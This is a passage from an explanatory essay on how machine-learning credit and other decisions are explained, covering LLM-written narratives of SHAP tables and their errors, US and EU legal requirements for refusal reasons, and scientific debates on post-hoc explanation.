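| Sign | debt towards refusal, clean record away from it | both towards refusal | 1 of 2 |
| Value | debt 42%, no default | debt 45%, default record not stated | 0 of 1, or 1 of 2 |

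The last row has two results because researchers treat omissions differently. Van den Bulck and colleagues exclude them, while He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, count them as correct. Ranking errors usually count twice, because a feature in the wrong position displaces another.

He and Martens tested whether a checker could repair such errors. The checker first found faults in 30 of 100 narratives, each about four features. It listed which features had an error of rank, sign or value, and the narrator rewrote the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both checker and narrator, the number of faulty narratives fell to 6 after one rewrite and 3 after two. The drop partly reflects the poor quality of the starting narratives, because He and Martens chose the worst of four sets from an older model to leave room for improvement.

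He and Martens also tried adding an agent that suggested ways to make the text flow better. After two rewrites, 28 narratives were still faulty, and rank accuracy had fallen from 0.905 to 0.860. The agent had suggested grouping similar features, or reversing a feature's influence to match common sense. Both changes make a text read more smoothly but match the table less closely.

The final count comes from the same kind of checker that guided the rewriting, so an error that this kind of checker can't detect would stay in the text and be left out of the count. He and Martens did not look for missed errors, because an earlier validation had found none. They did find many false alarms, often about words such as "slightly" and "minor". Five language models disagreed about which of these words implied more importance. A majority vote among the models improved the results for four of the five narrators,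 but it doesn't show how an applicant will read "slightly". Some of the narrators' rewrites were more helpful to readers, because they replaced vague words with phrases like "second most impactful".

### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck and colleagues studied narratives for 400 people who had received bad news from a random forest. They took 100 cases from each of four datasets, on loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admissions. These are the percentages of correct statements for each narrator, averaged over the datasets:

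| Narrator | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

Van den Bulck and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer mistakes, and they are probably right, but the kind of mistake is more informative than the rate. In 86% of the sign errors, the narrator presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad news. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods because they sound reasonable but contradict the table. The two small models made this error on more than half of all helpful features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

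Some false statements came from the narrator's general expectations. In the promotion data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini said it counted against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that longer experience indicates stability and commitment. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so these errors mostly affected women. The sign of the most important feature was correct for 37% of women and 70% of men, but changing only the personal details in the prompt hardly affected such errors.

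Other falsehoods appeared when the features in the table didn't explain the decision. For a third of the students sent to remedial classes, all three listed features pointed towards passing. The decision threshold was a predicted risk of only 10%, so a truthful letter would have had to explain that a low risk was enough. Instead, two of the narrators described strengths as weaknesses, and told students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past.

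One precaution is to hide a model's prediction from whoever interprets it until they have analysed the evidence. *DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) does this with an ensemble of decision trees that predicts how well a substance dissolves. The paper calls the ensemble transparent because its output is a weighted sum of readable rules, but it uses at least 176 features, and a language model turns its decision paths into prose for chemists. Hiding the predicted solubility gives the language model less opportunity to interpret the evidence to fit a known answer. It would not have prevented the mistake about work experience, which came from a general belief about careers.

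Narrators can also bring in facts that the predictive model never used. Van den Bulck and colleagues excluded personal attributes such as sex, race and health from the random forests but included them in some prompts, with a note that the model had not used them. Three of the five narrators still used health to explain decisions about students. GPT-4o mini mentioned it in 27.9% of narratives for students in poorer health and 1.8% of those for the rest. Nearly half of its mentions presented health as affecting the outcome.

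In the other three datasets, 45 of the 46 mentions of personal attributes were disclaimers, such as statements that race and gender had played no role. These were true, but they used up part of the 250-word limit. Among Claude Sonnet 4.6's law school letters, those with a disclaimer covered 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for those without. Non-white applicants received disclaimers about three times as often as white applicants, so they tended to get less explanation of their own case. Removing the attributes from the prompt eliminated nearly all these mentions but did not correct the false signs.

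### Tying the text back to the model

A narrative is exogenous even when the table behind it is endogenous. The language model that writes it is a second model with its own learned assumptions about borrowers and students, and it replaces the first model's features with words like "commitment". A program that prints a branch of the loan tree also turns a model into words, but it uses a few fixed sentences, so a developer can test all of them in advance. Each narrative needs its own check because a language model can write something new for each applicant.

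The scores above compare a narrative only with its table. He and Martens state their assumption that the table is faithful to the predictive model. But path-dependent TreeSHAP produces different tables for the two equivalent loan trees, and a narrative that retells either table accurately could get a perfect score.

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, propose a stricter comparison with the table. They trained a small language model to return an estimate for a student, explain it and recommend a decision. The explanation has to follow a sum, for example:

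0.31 = 0.23 + 0.09 − 0.02 + 0.01

Here 0.31 is the student's estimated chance of going to college and 0.23 is the average. Strong mathematics results add 0.09 and low family income subtracts 0.02. The remaining 0.01 is a residual that the listed terms don't explain. The audit checks that the arithmetic is consistent, that the text reports the residual, and that the features it cites are influential. Pan and colleagues chose this decomposition over Shapley values partly because Shapley values always add up exactly, which leaves no residual to report.

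On data from a national survey of American students, 98.8% of the explanations passed the audit and none contained an invented number. But in simulations, the text was just as fluent when the original estimates were poor, so readers can't judge an estimate by how well its explanation reads.

For the loan tree, the sum in percentage points is 60 − 5 + 45 = 100. A lender could check that the numbers in a letter add up, trace each number to its source in the table or the tree, reject any feature that the tree doesn't use, and run the tree on any altered applicant that the letter describes. Each check catches different falsehoods:

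| False sentence in the letter | Add up | Trace numbers | Check features | Run the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your clean record added 5 points and your debt added 45." | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| "Your clean record added 45 points and your debt took off 5." | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| "Your poor health also counted against you." | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| "With debt at 40% you would have got the loan." | missed | missed | missed | caught |
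| "We refused you because high debt shows poor discipline." | missed | missed | missed | missed |

In the first row, the points add up to 110 instead of 100. In the second, the sum is right but the numbers are assigned to the wrong features. The 40% in the fourth row is a real threshold from the tree, so tracing it to the tree reveals no error, but the tree refuses anyone whose debt is exactly 40%.

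The sentence about discipline passes every check because it contains no number, no foreign feature and no altered applicant. It still gives a false account of the decision, since the tree compares debt with a threshold and doesn't measure discipline. A lender could delete every sentence that doesn't correspond to a table entry or a run of the tree, but that would remove much of the cause-and-effect story that, according to Van den Bulck and colleagues, makes people prefer narratives to tables.

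## When is an explanation's origin a reason to trust it?

Suppose the lender removes every sentence it can't check and writes only, "You had no default in the past year and your debt was at least 40% of income, so our model refused you." The applicant at 42% can trust that this is true of the tree. But the tree may be wrong about people with that much debt, many of whom may repay in full, and the decision could be unfair even if the tree predicts repayment well. An endogenous origin is a reason to trust the letter's description of the tree, but not the tree's predictions or the fairness of the refusal.

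Real credit data show how far a true account of a model can be from the truth about borrowers. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several types of model that predict default on the FICO data. They scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's error grew:

| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
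|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

Logistic regression depends heavily on how much of their credit limit people use, while the additive model depends on it very little. Accurate explanations of the two models would therefore differ on what makes a borrower risky. The features probably carry overlapping information, so one model can learn from credit use what another learns from inquiries. The additive model is interpretable, but it was wrong about more than a quarter of new cases, and its terms explain its wrong predictions as exactly as its correct ones.

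Transparency can help indirectly. Rudin and colleagues argue that people can see the flaws in an understandable model and choose a better one from the many that are equally accurate. But people have to notice the flaws to do this, and the user studies in the previous section give little reason to expect that they will.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lending law requires lenders to give reasons that accurately reflect their decision process. When Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, it wanted applicants to get more useful information than that they had not met a lender's standards. The legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives a recent change of employment and over-extended finances as examples of useful reasons.

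Regulation B implements the Act. Under its official commentary, published by the Federal Reserve, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. An accurate notice can therefore leave out the 40% threshold that our applicant would most like to know.

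The commentary also distinguishes the lender's decision from other models used in making it. If a lender uses a credit score, American law may require it to disclose the key factors that lowered the score. But those factors don't count as the specific reasons for the refusal, which the lender must also give.

The wording seems to favour explanations of the computation over explanations of the outputs. For the forty applicants with both a default and high debt, the Shapley values assign 0.2 to each problem, but the loan tree stopped at the default test. If "actually considered" means considered for that applicant, the lender should name only the default. Two more rules in the Federal Reserve commentary support this reading. When one negative factor causes an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor. When a decision combines a scoring system with a loan officer's judgement, the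 reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. Two lenders who refuse the same people could therefore owe them different reasons.

### One refusal, two main reasons

Under the commentary, a lender can choose reasons from a score in more than one way. It can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

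These comparisons can give different results, even on the second lender's small scorecard. It gives 3 points for a default, 2 for high debt and 1 for a new job, and the lender refuses anyone with 3 or more. Points count against the applicant, so a shortfall is an excess of points. Suppose that a fifth of the applicants in each of the four groups are new in their jobs. Eight of the hundred then pass with 2 points, the most allowed for a loan. All eight have high debt and no other problem.

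| | Default | Debt | Job | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Average of all hundred | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | |
| Excess over that average | −1.5 | +1 | +0.8 | debt |
| Average of the eight who only just passed | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| Excess over that average | 0 | 0 | +1 | job |

Both reasons are true. The applicant has more debt points than the average applicant and, unlike the people who barely qualified for the loan, has a new job. An applicant who hears "debt" may try to pay some off, while one who hears "length of employment" may wait four months. Either change would have been enough to pass. The lender could name both reasons, since the commentary only discourages listing more than four, but debt wouldn't make the list under the second comparison because the applicant has no more debt points than the people who barely qualified.

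The result also depends on what "slightly above" means. If the comparison group includes the eight people who passed with 1 point, all new in their jobs, the averages become 1 for debt and 0.5 for the job. The applicant then exceeds the averages by 1 for debt and 0.5 for the job, so debt is again the main reason.

The excesses over the average of all hundred are the scorecard's interventional Shapley values. The other method subtracts the averages of a different group. Both methods take the points from the model and the comparison group from outside it, so knowing that a reason is endogenous isn't enough to know which reason the applicant will get.

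### Reasons from post-hoc methods

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau considered lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify specific reasons for their decisions. It said that these lenders must still give accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own methods is no defence. In a note, the Bureau added that post-hoc explanations approximate models, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate the approximations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

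In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Bureau withdrew that guidance effective 12 May 2025, along with a later circular on the proper use of its sample refusal forms. The Bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 67 withdrawn documents and explains how lawyers can still use them in court (NCLC, 2025).

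The Bureau's warning about post-hoc methods is no longer in place, but lenders who use them must still give accurate reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require it. The Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three changes listed in a law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, concerns the statement of reasons.

I think the warning was sound. The surrogate rule that counted credit cards matched all 100 of the loan tree's decisions, yet a letter based on it could cite a factor the lender had never scored. The earlier debt bands would do less harm here. They put the threshold in the wrong place, but the notice only has to name the factor, and "debt" is correct.

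### Accurate reasons and unfair decisions

A lender's reason for refusing a loan can be accurate and still be evidence of unfair lending. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. The second lender uses one such record, time in the current job. If members of one ethnic group change jobs more often, this factor will lower their approval rate, yet "length of employment" would still be an accurate reason in every letter. Finding the pattern requires comparing refusals across groups, which can't be done from a single letter.

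The legal test for fairness has also changed, separately from the rule on reasons. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a seemingly neutral practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. The Bureau's 2026 rule removed this test, effective 21 July. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that this goes against 50 years of consistent authority. A refusal letter from the second lender could be equally accurate before and after that date, even though the legal position of the policy behind it changed.

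Explanations can still make unfair decisions less likely. The CFPB circular quotes a court's view that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. Applicants can also use the reasons to correct mistakes in their files. Colorado is going further. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and provide a way to correct errors. For showing and correcting that data, the loan tree's full branch is better than the shortened rule because it includes the default record that the tree checked.

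### Rights to an explanation in Europe

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar problem in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

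An exact endogenous explanation can therefore fall short of the legal standard. A lender that sends an applicant all the lookup tables of a generalized additive model has described the computation truthfully, but probably not intelligibly. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual describes very little of a model's procedure. Günther and colleagues also proved that counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, meaning one without jumps or sharp corners.

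Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 said this article would apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so the date from which lenders must comply is now less certain.

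Günther and colleagues say that the meaning of such rights is still under debate, but that a developer can't just invent an explanation. They find it hard to imagine that local post-hoc methods in their current form would be appropriate under the Act. Their objection is about the information in an explanation, not where it came from, so it would apply equally to Shapley values that a lender computed on its own very deep tree.

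### Explaining a model and explaining the world

A loan applicant wants to know about the model because the model made the decision. Scientists more often want to learn about what the model was trained to predict, such as a disease. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can help them, since scientists already learn from idealised models that are false in known ways. Oh's "bounded factivity" applies the same standard to explanations, which can be useful if people acknowledge the simplifications and test what the explanations suggest.

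The main example is a study of pancreatic tissue by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes. Research on the disease has centred on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the explanations showed that the best network relied on two other types of hormone-producing cell and on nerve structures. They also highlighted fat cells near the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. The team then measured the distances between islets and fat cells and found that, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index, islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

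The evidence for this finding comes from the measurements. The researchers used the explanations to decide where to measure, and an imperfect explanation can help with that because a wrong suggestion should fail the later test.

Oh also replies to Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, arguing that a transparent model itself only approximates the world, so accepting one approximation is much like accepting the other. The analogy is reasonable for a scientist, although an explanation from a surrogate adds a second approximation to the first. It fails for the loan applicant because the tree, though it may be a crude picture of borrowers, produced the refusal and the surrogate did not. Oh acknowledges that the defence rests mainly on one case study and offers no measure of how tight the bounds should be.

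Two years later, Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, set a limit on what such explanations can establish. They describe a chain:

f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the phenomenon, h* is the model that approximates it, and g* is an explanation that approximates the model. The model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and the explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither property shows whether the model works in the same way as the phenomenon, and Oh and Jin argue that no improvement in either would change that. They work through three cases.

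In the first case, networks detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image, correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch. The markers helped predict infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps highlighted markers and diseased lung in the same way, so researchers needed outside knowledge to tell which was spurious.

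In the second case, the false clue works everywhere that anyone can test. Suppose sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones for their X-rays. A model that relies on the position and one that detects the disease itself would make the same predictions. A sick patient in a healthy patient's position would show which model is which, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both require knowledge about the phenomenon that the model doesn't supply.

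In the third case, the model has no false clue and agrees with the phenomenon on every input. The two loan trees show why this isn't enough either. Suppose the phenomenon is a committee of loan officers who check for a default first and then look at debt. Both trees match all the committee's decisions, but only the tree that tests default first has branches that give the committee's steps in the right order. Each explanation is faithful to its own tree, so someone who knew only the committee's decisions couldn't tell which explanation had the order right.

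Oh and Jin aim their argument at opaque models, but this example uses only transparent ones, and its branches are read directly from them. An endogenous origin can make an explanation more faithful to the model, but the chain was already faithful and lacked something else.

They consider the reply that scientists could build known causes into a model, so that a faithful explanation of the model would also describe the world. They accept that it might, but the knowledge then comes from the scientists who chose the structure. The model could still work differently from the phenomenon below the level of detail that the scientists specified.

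I find the argument convincing, partly because its target is narrow. Oh and Jin reject claims about how a phenomenon *actually* works if they rest on reliability and faithfulness alone. They allow claims about how it could *possibly* work if prior theory, comparable systems or a possible experiment gives scientists a reason to take them seriously. The diabetes study fits this well. It measured an association involving the distance between islets and fat cells, but the idea that signals from fat cells impair the islets remains a hypothesis. As Oh and Jin say, few scientists would publish a mechanism based on a feature attribution alone.

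### Where exogenous explanations are useful

Exogenous explanations are useful for raising hypotheses and for studying closed models. Outsiders who have only a list of past decisions can't read the model or run it on new cases, so a surrogate fitted to the list may be the best they can do. It can show a pattern that deserves investigation, but the accusation against COMPAS shows the danger of treating that pattern as the model's own rule. Outsiders who can submit made-up cases can also test counterfactuals. Oh's defence assumes that researchers can access the model, so it doesn't settle how much to trust surrogates of closed models.

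Exogenous explanations can also suit their audience. A customer may prefer "heavy debt" to a ratio with a threshold, and the phrase is just as accurate if the lender defines "heavy" as "at least 40%".

In each of these uses, people have reason to trust an explanation only after it has passed a check that fits its claim, such as a new measurement, a run of the model or a comparison of thresholds. A surrogate that has passed such a check deserves more trust than an untested extraction routine.

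### When the explainer has an interest in the result

A lender usually chooses the explanation method, and it may want to avoid a lawsuit or keep its model secret. Bordt and colleagues (2022), cited by Günther and colleagues, found that post-hoc explanations do not serve their purpose in many legal contexts. Different methods, and different settings of one method, often give widely different results. Since there is no agreed right answer, a lender can try several and send the one that suits it best. Günther and colleagues also cite research on developing models and explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless.

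An explainer can mislead even an outsider who runs it. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this for LIME and SHAP in 2020. Both methods query a model with altered cases, many of which don't resemble real people. A dishonest lender's program can detect these cases and apply a harmless rule to them while discriminating against real applicants. The explainer then describes mostly the harmless rule.

A transparent model makes that trick easy to see if someone independent can inspect the whole program, but the lender can still choose among true explanations. Suppose the second lender knows that regulators are suspicious of employment records. It can compare our applicant with all hundred applicants, report only the largest excess, and write "debt". The job factor, which the other accepted comparison would have put first, doesn't appear in the letter. FaithfulDefense relies on the same freedom when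 it pads true rules to reveal as little as possible.

A regulator could reduce this freedom by fixing the comparison group and the number of reasons before the lender sees any applications. An auditor with the scorecard, the applicant's data and the group averages could then recompute the reasons in seconds. Günther and colleagues cite a result that auditing explanations in hindsight is hard, which is another argument for giving auditors the model as well as the letters. An applicant who can see neither the scorecard nor an independent audit must rely on the lender's claim that the reasons came from the model.
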